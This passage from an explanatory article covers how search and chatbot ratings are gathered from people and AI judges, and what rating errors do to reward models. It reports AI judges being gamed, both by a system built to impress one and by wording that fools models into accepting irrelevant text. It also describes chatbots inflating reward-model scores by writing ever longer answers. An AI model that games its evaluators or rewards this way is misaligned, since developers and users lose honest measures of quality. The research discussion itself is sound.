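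The team then writes a prompt, which serves as the rating guidelines. In a public version of the experiment, the prompt defined a scale from 0 (not relevant) to 2 (highly relevant) and included the query and the text of the page. The most useful prompts also asked GPT-4 to score how well the page matched the topic and how trustworthy it was before giving an overall score. The team compared each prompt's labels with human ones and kept the prompt whose labels matched best.

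The model's agreement with trained human assessors depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across 32 versions, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for the separate scores raised it by 0.21 on average, while telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered it slightly. The researchers then paraphrased the best prompt 42 times, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 with no visible reason in the text for the differences. In an earlier study, kappa between two groups of trained people was 0.52.

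Against Bing's own gold labels, the model did better than every group of people:

| Labeller at Bing | Accuracy compared with typical crowdworkers | Cost compared with typical crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | – | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers | +19% | 5 times |
| Employees | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One-twentieth |

Microsoft was describing its own system, and the figures depend on how well the company had trained its crowdworkers. But it also used the labels to retrain parts of Bing's ranking software and reported about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

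Trained assessors still check the model by relabeling a sample of its recent work every week. Specialists investigate any change in how often the assessors' labels differ from the model's, and they side with the model about as often as with the assessors.

Prompts can be much cruder than rating guidelines. The prompt that Amazon uses in production, printed in *PRECISE* (2026), has two grades. A product is relevant if it matches any part of the search, and irrelevant if it merely goes with what the customer wanted. If someone searched for a red leather sofa, a grey fabric sofa would count as relevant and a sofa cover presumably would not. Google's scale for Search would give a rater five grades to tell these apart.

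### Results at Pinterest and Walmart

Pinterest and Walmart instead trained small models on human ratings. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) used about 2.6 million ratings in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*. On a five-point scale, their model matched a person's rating exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one point 92 percent of the time. It can label 150,000 results in half an hour on a single graphics processor.

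This let Pinterest measure much smaller changes in search quality. The smallest change an experiment could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 1.5 percent with human ratings alone, and 0.25 percent or less with the model. Most of the gain came from dividing searches by topic and popularity before sampling, which needs more labels than Pinterest could afford to collect from people.

At Walmart, three trained annotators produce about 3,000 labels a day at $0.50 per label. Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRelAnnotator*, trained three models of increasing size to judge whether a sponsored product suits a search. The smallest model labels each case first, and its label is kept if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the case passes to the next model, and if none of the three is confident enough, the label is decided by a vote among them. The smallest model settled 75 percent of cases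 and was right on 91 percent of those. The vote settled the hardest 7 percent and was right on 79 percent of those.

Overall, the system matched the human label 89 percent of the time, about as often as Walmart's annotators agree with each other. It has produced more than 150 million labels since 2024. The annotators would need about 137 years to produce that many, at a cost of $75 million, so Walmart would probably never have paid people to do most of this work.

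The human labels were still essential. Rokon and colleagues trained their models on 1.2 million labelled pairs, which would cost $600,000 at $0.50 each. They found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 were right only 68 and 70 percent of the time without such training. Both models are now several generations old, so the gap has probably shrunk.

Prices for human ratings also vary. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a paper about hate speech on TikTok, a label cost 8.3 cents from a person and about a tenth of a cent from GPT-5.2.

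Some companies divide the work between models and people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair that decides when a product needs a more expensive model and when it needs a human reviewer. The reviewers' labels help improve the prompts and rules, so the share of work that needs a person should gradually fall. *A Case-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for E-Commerce Search Relevance* (2026) describes an "Annotator Agent" meant to replace human labellers. The agent looks up the search query on the web, drafts several possible labels with reasons, and chooses among them using written standards.

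### Ads inside chatbot answers

Models have done worse at predicting how people feel about ads in a chatbot's answer. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each of 258 conversations, placing the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it, or after it. People compared two versions at a time and chose one or a tie on six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which ad they would be more likely to click.

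Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human choice only 44 to 50 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the two versions also changed which one the models chose in 31 percent of cases on average, and in 24 percent for the most consistent model. A much smaller model trained on the human choices did better than all eight, matching those choices 51 percent of the time for ads labelled as sponsored and 56 percent for unlabelled ones.

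The low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The dataset has only one human judgement per question for each pair of versions, so it can't show how often two people would have agreed. If two people would agree only 55 percent of the time, a model that matched the human judgement 50 percent of the time would be doing quite well.

The models' preference for one position is harder to excuse. People liked unlabelled ads best late in the answer and labelled ads best after it. Seven of the eight models preferred the end in both cases, often much more strongly than people did. An advertising company that relied on the models would have missed that a "sponsored" label changes where people want the ad.

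### The case for replacing raters

Supporters of replacing human raters with AI can point to cost, speed and the faults of human raters. In one study that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document again gave it their original label only 52 percent of the time.

They can also argue that a client rarely needs every label to be right. The client usually wants to know which version of its search engine is better, and many errors cancel out over thousands of results. Upadhyay (2024) tested this in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, using data from TREC, a long-running series of search experiments organised by the US standards agency NIST. Nineteen teams submitted 77 sets of search results, and rankings of these sets based on an AI tool called UMBRELA were very close to those based on human assessors. Upadhyay concluded that the tool could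 replace fully manual judgements for this purpose.

The usual measure of how closely two rankings agree is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.89 here, so the two methods ordered only 5 or 6 percent of pairs of systems differently.

### Circular evaluation and shared bias

Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that much of this agreement came from telling good systems from bad ones, which is easy. Among the best 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the methods disagreed about which system was better in about a quarter of the pairs. A company improving an already good search engine needs to make this kind of comparison.

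For the experiment, they had also entered a system designed to score well with an AI judge. It collected results from 15 searches and used GPT-4o to pick the best. The system ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by the human assessors' labels.

An AI rater can end up partly rating its own output even if nobody cheats. Language models are good at reordering search results, so developers have good reason to use them, and a similar model may then rate the results. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40, meaning that the AI and human rankings disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human ones.

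The human assessors had judged only 27 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain, particularly for five systems. The reordering also improved the results by human standards, which counts in the model's favour. But the objection applies even to a much better model, because it would still make some mistakes, and a system built around it would repeat them without losing marks.

Because of the objection, Pinterest still uses human ratings for experiments that change its relevance-ranking models, even though its AI ratings showed little bias in tests.

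*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) warned of circularity. According to Clarke and Dietz, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) was the first to show by experiment that AI judges have a related bias towards search systems that use AI for ranking. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) showed that some wording leads models to accept irrelevant text, a weakness people can exploit.

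AI judges may also be too lenient. Upadhyay found human assessors stricter than UMBRELA. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that prompted models accepted many more documents than people did. The models' agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32 to 0.58, compared with 0.81 to 0.88 for small classifiers trained on human labels for each topic. But the best prompt in the public part of the Bing study rejected more documents than people did. A client therefore has to measure its own model's leniency instead of applying a standard correction.

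### Weaker results outside English

Pinterest's model, trained mostly on English data, matched human ratings less closely outside the United States. The rank correlation between its scores for each search and scores from human ratings was 0.82 in the United States, 0.62 in France and 0.61 in Germany. The average error was still small, so Pinterest considered the model good enough for France and Germany.

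French and German are easy cases for AI judges because models are trained on a lot of text in both. In the MENLO study, a trained judge did far better in Turkish than in Bengali. For many other languages, nobody has checked how well AI judges perform. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned AI judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual work or for languages with little data. Many of the 33 relied on a single model. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found only modest correlations between AI and human ratings, from 0.22 to 0.46. Its only human ratings outside English were for translations involving African languages, so its results for summaries, questions and mathematics in such languages were not checked against human ratings.

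How closely AI labels match human labels can also depend on the measure. In earlier studies of Brazilian Portuguese, reviewed in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), AI labels ranked search systems much as human labels did on three measures but not on two others, one of which was simply the share of relevant results in the top ten.

An AI rater is most tempting in small locales, because human raters are hard to find there. The same shortage will make it hard for the client to find enough people to test the AI rater.

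### Keeping the human check independent

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that some human ratings are necessary, if only to choose the prompt and notice when the model makes mistakes. A cheap way to get them is to show people the model's label and ask them to correct it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators did subjective tasks with or without such suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers tested the model against labels made with suggestions, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

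AI assistance can still help raters when there is a fact to check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preference comparisons, found that people working with AI tools did better than people alone, particularly on objective tasks such as mathematics. But when raters are testing the model itself, they should commit to an answer before they see the model's.

Covert AI use spoils the test in the same way, but without the client knowing. Suppose a model matches people's real judgements 70 percent of the time. If a fifth of the ratings in the test are secretly copied from that model's answers, the model will appear to match people 76 percent of the time.

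With genuine human ratings, a client can correct a model's bias without asking people to rate everything. *PRECISE* applies this idea, known as prediction-powered estimation, to search rankings. Suppose a model labels 100,000 results and marks 85 percent as relevant. People rate a random 1,000 of them and mark 80 percent as relevant, compared with the model's 85 percent for the same 1,000. The client subtracts the five-point difference and reports 80 percent. If the people and the model disagreed on 9 percent of the sample, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,800 human ratings. But if the raters had copied all 1,000 answers from the model, the difference would be zero, and the client would report 85 percent with great confidence.

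## How ratings enter AI systems and what rating errors do

When Ana rates a chatbot's answer, the client can use her rating to measure how good the chatbot is, which doesn't change it, or to train it to produce more of what raters liked. Many companies use ratings for both. Rokon and colleagues, for example, list training, evaluation and finding the causes of failures as uses for relevance labels at Walmart.

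An error in a measurement can lead engineers to launch a bad change or reject a good one. If a model is trained on incorrect ratings, the errors can affect how it treats pages, ads and questions that no rater has seen.

### Ratings that measure Google Search

Google mostly describes its raters as a way to measure how well Search works. Sullivan said in 2020 that ratings "are not used directly for search ranking". In 2019, Google ran 383,605 quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments, which helped it make more than 3,600 improvements to Search.

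Most of the quality tests needed few new ratings, Pandu Nayak testified in *USA v Google* (2023). Google keeps sets of perhaps 15,000 searches and has raters judge all the results. It uses these ratings to calculate the set's IS score, its main measure of search quality. To test a change to the software, an engineer runs the same searches through the changed version. Most of the results are pages that already have ratings, sometimes in a different order. Google sends only the unrated pages to raters and calculates the score again.

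Engineers need little or no approval to run such a test, so they run many. The figure discussed in court for 2020 was 616,386. Side-by-side experiments are slower because raters have to make new judgments for each one.

Reusing ratings helps explain why the number of quality tests has grown faster than the number of raters. It also lets one mistake affect many tests. If a rater gives Highly Meets to a page with outdated medical advice, every experiment that moves the page up gets undeserved credit until someone corrects the rating. More tests on the same searches won't expose the mistake, because they all use the same rating.

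Raters as a group may also differ from users. An internal Google document shown to Nayak warned that users may have years of experience with a topic, while raters "have only a few minutes to grasp" it. Nayak accepted that a better IS score might not mean better results for users, but he said Google's experiments had shown people using Search more when the score improved. This is good evidence for the score because it comes from users' behaviour, but it is an average, so some users may still be worse off.

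### Ratings that train Google Search

Google also uses ratings to train part of Search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), a September ruling in the antitrust case against Google, found that Google's RankEmbed models rely on two main sources of data: a sample from 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters. Google also uses these scores to measure the quality of results. According to Nayak's testimony, Google trains the newer version, RankEmbed BERT, on searches and clicks and then fine-tunes it on the raters' scores.

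RankEmbed turns a search into a list of numbers and a page into another list. It multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes used as a trial exhibit. A higher total means a better match. Real lists are long, but an invented example with two numbers shows how this works:

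| Text | Numbers | Match with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "carrot cake recipe" | 0.9, 0.2 | |
| Page with a recipe | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 |
| Page about growing carrots | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36 |

If raters give the recipe a high grade and the gardening page a low one, training adjusts the model to raise the recipe's total and lower the gardening page's. The model calculates a page's numbers from its content, so the adjustment also changes the totals for other recipes and gardening pages, including those published after the raters finished.

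Google's statement and the court's finding can therefore both be true. Google doesn't look up a page's rating to rank it, and a recipe that raters liked could even drop if the adjusted model scores another one higher. But the ratings shape a model that can score any page. Google acknowledged this use in its 2023 overview. Sullivan's earlier post mentioned only measurement, so a reader could easily have concluded that ratings affected ranking only by helping engineers choose which changes to launch.

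It is unclear how much the ratings influence search results. Google has not disclosed what share of RankEmbed's training data comes from raters, and RankEmbed is one of several systems that contribute to a page's final score. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors the search logs behind RankEmbed but not the raters' scores, so the competitors can't check those scores for errors.

Google has far more clicks than ratings, but according to the notes of the call, it avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor guide to what helps users. A link may also get more clicks just because it is at the top of the page. Raters avoid some of these problems, but they have to guess what the user wanted. In court, a lawyer gave the example of someone who has some experience hanging a 500-pound picture and wants advanced advice. Nayak replied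 that raters should think of the typical user, who has probably never done it.

If Google uses human ratings for both training and measurement, they can hide errors just as AI ratings can. If raters give high grades to pages that sound authoritative but are wrong, fine-tuning may teach RankEmbed to favour those pages, and the IS score will then rise. Google would need other evidence, such as live experiments or specialist reviews, to notice the problem.

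### What is known about ad ratings

Google has revealed less about how it uses ad ratings. Search Engine Land's *How AI shapes Google’s Search Ads rankings revealed in trial exhibit* describes language models that estimate how relevant ads are and filter out poor ads, and other models that predict clicks and purchases. The article doesn't mention raters. They could be helping to train these models, test them, or both.

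Google has also built a model that predicts how easily people can navigate the page an ad leads to, according to its *Search ads and the importance of landing page navigation*. In a passage quoted on slides from the U.S. Department of Justice, Google's Jerry Dischler testified that the company runs "roughly a thousand experiments per year" on the quality of search ads. Some of those experiments may use ratings, but his remark doesn't show whether they do. The 2025 ruling also leaves this open because the court heard no specific testimony about Google's "AdBrain" ad models.

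Some online retailers are more open. At JD, a Chinese retailer, human ratings help train a large "teacher" model to judge whether a product suits a search, according to *AGPO* (2026). The teacher then labels examples for a smaller "student" model, which is fast enough to filter out unsuitable ads before the rest are ranked. A rater's mistake may therefore pass through both models and keep a suitable ad off the page.

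*AGPO* describes the teacher's accuracy as an upper limit on the whole system. That is a fair warning about mistakes the teacher makes consistently, but if the teacher's errors are random, the student may average some of them out and become more accurate than the teacher.

AliExpress has used human ratings to measure a change to its ads. For a week, it used a new relevance model on 10 percent of its traffic and a comparable older design on another 10 percent, according to *Thinking Broad, Acting Fast* (2026). Both models score ads on a scale such as 0 to 4, and AliExpress filters out the ads with the lowest scores. With the new model, revenue per thousand ad views rose by 1.42 percent, the click rate by 0.48 percent and human-rated relevance by 0.4 percent. The human ratings are useful because revenue could also have risen if the ads had become more tempting but less relevant.

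At Walmart, outside annotators labelled 30,000 pairs of searches and products for a comparison of relevance models, as reported in *Enhancement of E-commerce Sponsored Search Relevancy with LLM* (2026).

### How preferences become scores

A preference comparison gives neither answer a score, so a reward model has to find scores that would explain the raters' choices. The usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

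P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. If A's score is 0.85 higher, A has a 70 percent chance. The gap between the scores is the log-odds of the preference, here ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85.

During training, each choice of A widens the gap in A's favour, and each choice of B reduces it. A choice has a larger effect when the model gave it a lower probability. If the model gives A a 70 percent chance, a choice of A raises the gap by an amount proportional to 0.30, and a choice of B lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.70. When 70 out of 100 raters choose A, the increases and decreases cancel out (70 × 0.30 = 30 × 0.70), so the gap stays at 0.85.

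Most pairs get far fewer than 100 ratings, often just one. But the reward model calculates its scores from the text, so it can combine evidence from similar pairs. If raters usually prefer answers that admit uncertainty, the model can learn to score such answers higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### What random errors do

Raters sometimes click the wrong button or misread an answer. Let p be the share of careful raters who would choose A, and let e be the share of choices that get flipped by accident. A choice of A can reach the data in two ways: the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does. The share of recorded choices for A is therefore:

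(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.70 and e is 0.20, the recorded share is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62. The gap the reward model learns falls from 0.85 to ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49.

The client also needs more comparisons to be sure that A is better, because A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 12. Chance variation in the recorded share falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the client needs about (20 / 12)² = 2.8 times as many to be equally sure. For example, 70 percent is two standard errors above an even split with 25 comparisons, but it takes about 70 comparisons for 62 percent to be two standard errors above.

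| Choices flipped | Recorded preference for A | Gap in scores | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 1 times |
| 5% | 68% | 0.75 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

If fewer than half of the choices are flipped, A stays ahead, and enough data will show that it is better. The same calculation applies when a client uses preferences to measure a system, as in Google's side-by-side experiments.

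A client that knows the error rate can also reverse the formula. The client could estimate this rate from the vendor's gold items. With 20 percent of choices flipped, a recorded share of 0.62 becomes (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.70. The correction restores the size of the preference, but the client still needs the extra comparisons to measure it precisely.

If suitable pairs are plentiful, the client should usually spend its money on rating new pairs instead of rating each pair several times and taking a majority vote. If raters make random errors 20 percent of the time, rating three similar pairs once each gives about 1.7 times as much information as a majority vote of three ratings on one pair.

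Random errors shrink strong preferences more than slight ones. Suppose 99 percent of careful raters would reject a dangerous answer. The true gap in scores is 4.60, but it falls to 1.35 if 20 percent of choices are flipped. The same errors reduce the ratio between this gap and the gap for a 70 percent preference from 5.4 to 2.8. A chatbot trained on these scores may therefore give too little weight to avoiding dangerous answers relative to small improvements in style.

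Error rates also differ between pairs, as *CleanRM* (2026) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) point out. Raters disagree more when a request is complex or ambiguous, so correcting every pair with one average error rate would overcorrect the easy pairs and undercorrect the hard ones. *CleanRM* tries to deal with this by training on many noisy labels and a few clean ones.

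### What systematic errors do

Some rating errors consistently favour one kind of answer. For example, longer answers tend to look more helpful to raters, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Suppose careful raters prefer a short answer to a long one by 60 percent to 40, but raters don't read properly on a fifth of tasks. If they click at random on those tasks, the long answer gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42 percent of the choices and still loses. If they always choose the long answer on those tasks, it gets 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52 percent and wins.

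More data makes this second result worse. With 100 comparisons, 52 percent is hard to distinguish from an even split, so the client might remain unsure. With 10,000, it is four standard errors above 50 percent, so the client would be very confident that the worse answer was better.

Repeating tasks and comparing raters would not reveal a shared habit of choosing the longer answer, or a mistake that several raters had copied from the same chatbot. Gold items can reveal the habit only if the shorter answer is clearly better in some of them.

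Whether a rater makes an error by favoring flattering answers depends on the instructions. OpenAI wants its Project Lily contractors to notice flattery, but a rater asked for a personal opinion may simply enjoy it, and a high rating would then follow the instructions.

AI raters also make systematic errors. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* reports that wording that included words from the search misled models, even though they performed as well as human judges overall. A search engine trained on such labels could learn to reward pages that merely repeat the search words.

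Training can make a small bias much larger. If the reward model gives longer answers slightly higher scores, a chatbot can keep raising its score by adding paragraphs. It may end up writing answers much longer than any the raters saw, for which the reward model's scores are little more than guesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes and controlling for length when evaluating answers, though controlling for length works only if somebody already suspects that length is the problem.

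### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers usually study label noise by adding errors to the data on purpose. The standard method, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), is to pick a fixed share of comparisons at random and swap the preferred and rejected answers. Researchers then know exactly how many labels they have changed, but real raters' mistakes are probably less evenly spread.

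Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences released by Anthropic, and trained two kinds of reward model on the results, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. With 10 percent of labels flipped, accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the preferred answer the higher score, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model was still above 61 percent accuracy with 30 percent flipped, and fell to 50 percent, the level of chance, only when half the labels were flipped.

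The gap between the scores shrank much sooner. It halved when about 16 percent of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Under the formula for random errors, a slight preference loses half its gap at about 25 percent, and a strong one sooner. The smaller model's result fits the formula if most of its preferences were strong, while the larger model held up better than the formula predicts. Wu suggests that a model's capacity affects how well it tolerates wrong labels, but the two models also had different designs.

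Accuracy can hide the damage because it depends only on which answer has the higher score, and because new mistakes can be offset by corrections. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the model's preference changed on 11 percent of pairs. If the changes were measured on the same pairs as accuracy, about 6 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 1 percentage point.

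Wu also compared errors on easy and difficult pairs. Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying because raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But the test was harsher than real rating because it reversed every close pair, whereas a rater who can't tell which of two similar answers is better would guess right about half the time.

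To test how bad labels affect the choice of answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and a model trained on the original labels judged the choice. The reward model trained with half the labels flipped chose answers that were no better than answers picked at random. Its highest score still rose as it had more answers to choose from, but that would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

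This experiment covers only choosing among finished answers, not training a chatbot. The judge had also learned from HH-RLHF, so it shared whatever errors the original raters had made. Having people compare the chosen answers would have been better.

### When training tolerates errors

Other results are more encouraging. Earlier experiments cited by Wu found that reward models could cope with random flips in up to 30 or 40 percent of labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, which record how much better one answer is, and replaced some of the labels with random ones:

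| Labels replaced at random | Score on RewardBench | Score on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

On RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of whether a reward model prefers the better answer, models trained with a quarter of the labels replaced at random did about as well as those trained on clean data. With half replaced, they still learned a good deal. These percentages are not directly comparable with Wu's, which count flipped labels, because a random label sometimes matches the original. With only two choices, replacing half the labels at random reverses about a quarter of them.

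The models also performed well when the labels were systematically shifted, scoring between 0.647 and 0.673 on RM-Bench, so not every systematic error is harmful. If a rater calls every small improvement a large one, a client can still learn which answer the rater prefers. A bias toward long answers is worse because it can change which answer gets the higher rating.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested label noise by flipping 10, 30 or 50 percent of its labels for which of two preferences was stronger. One version of its method became slightly more accurate as the noise increased, perhaps because the noise stopped the model from fitting the training data too closely. But the correlations used to test both versions fell, so, as in Wu's study, accuracy alone made the effect of the noise look better than it was.

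Errors also matter when a developer trains a model on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. A wrong label here is an incorrect answer in the answer key, perhaps supplied by a careless expert. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of label errors, and performance was measurably worse when 20 to 30 percent of labels were wrong. The models also reasoned less. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, their average output fell from 1,343 tokens (pieces of text) with clean data to 932 when all the labels were wrong.

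"Destructive" may be too strong a word for the losses at intermediate noise levels, though. With 50 percent noise, several methods intended to improve training ended up only 3.1 to 7.3 percent below a standard method with clean data. That is still a large loss for a client competing to have the best model, but another developer might reasonably consider accepting some wrong answers if doing so let it collect many more problems.

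### How noisy real ratings are

The experiments show what happens at a given error rate, but the rate in real data is hard to measure because somebody has to decide which labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimates for several public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |
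| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are hard to believe as rates of random error. If 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF were random mistakes, even a perfect model would match only about 61 percent of the labels. Wu's smaller model did slightly better than that after he flipped 30 percent of its training labels, assuming he tested it on the original labels. Either the estimate is too high, or many of the supposed errors follow patterns that a model can learn.

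Agreement between raters gives another estimate. Wu cites a 63 percent agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and the people who labelled HH-RLHF. If every pair had a correct answer and both sides made random errors equally often, each would have been wrong about 25 percent of the time. The client would then need 3.9 times as many comparisons as with perfect raters. But much of the disagreement was probably a real difference in taste, so this estimate is likely too high as well.

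Raters sometimes contradict a task's official reward more often than random guesses would. In two datasets for training a simulated robot hand, people's choices did so 60 and 55 percent of the time, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). The paper attributes its method's poor results on these tasks to noise in the ratings, but people clicking at random would be wrong only about half the time. Unless the datasets were very small, the raters were probably looking for something else, such as smooth movement, and more ratings of the same kind would have trained the robot to do the wrong thing more reliably.

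Raters can also misjudge why they made a choice. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. On four tasks per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap 91 percent of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

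People can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, which is a problem for audits that rely on written explanations. Wu's result is weaker evidence that the original choices were wrong, because Wu swapped the answers only after people had chosen, and someone who misses a swap might still choose the same answer if asked again.

Labels can be wrong even when raters are careful, because some errors happen after the ratings are in. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but nobody found the bug until months after the dataset's release. A vendor could miss such a bug even if it audited its raters perfectly.

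### From a vendor's exam to a deployed model

These experiments altered labels artificially or studied existing datasets. None changed a vendor's exam or audit and measured the effect on a chatbot that people use. Meta's MENLO study comes closer, since it used ratings from screened raters to train a judge and then used a judge to improve a chatbot. But it didn't train another chatbot on ratings from unscreened people, so it can't show how much the screening helped.

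A client could test this directly by giving the same comparisons to two groups of applicants, one that had passed the exam and one chosen without it. It would train a separate reward model and chatbot on each group's choices, then ask a third group to compare the chatbots without knowing which was which. The third group should include people who hadn't taken the exam, because judges who had learned the same rules as the screened raters might favour their chatbot for that reason alone.

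In the earlier example of an exam with 20 items and a pass mark of 16, screening raised average accuracy from 80 to 86 percent. If the remaining errors were random and equally common on every task, the noise formula implies that 100 comparisons from the screened raters would be worth about 144 from the unscreened ones. Unscreened ratings would be better value if they cost at least 31 percent less. But this calculation leaves out systematic errors, which the exam could reduce by teaching raters not to favor responses for their length, or increase if its answer key is wrong.
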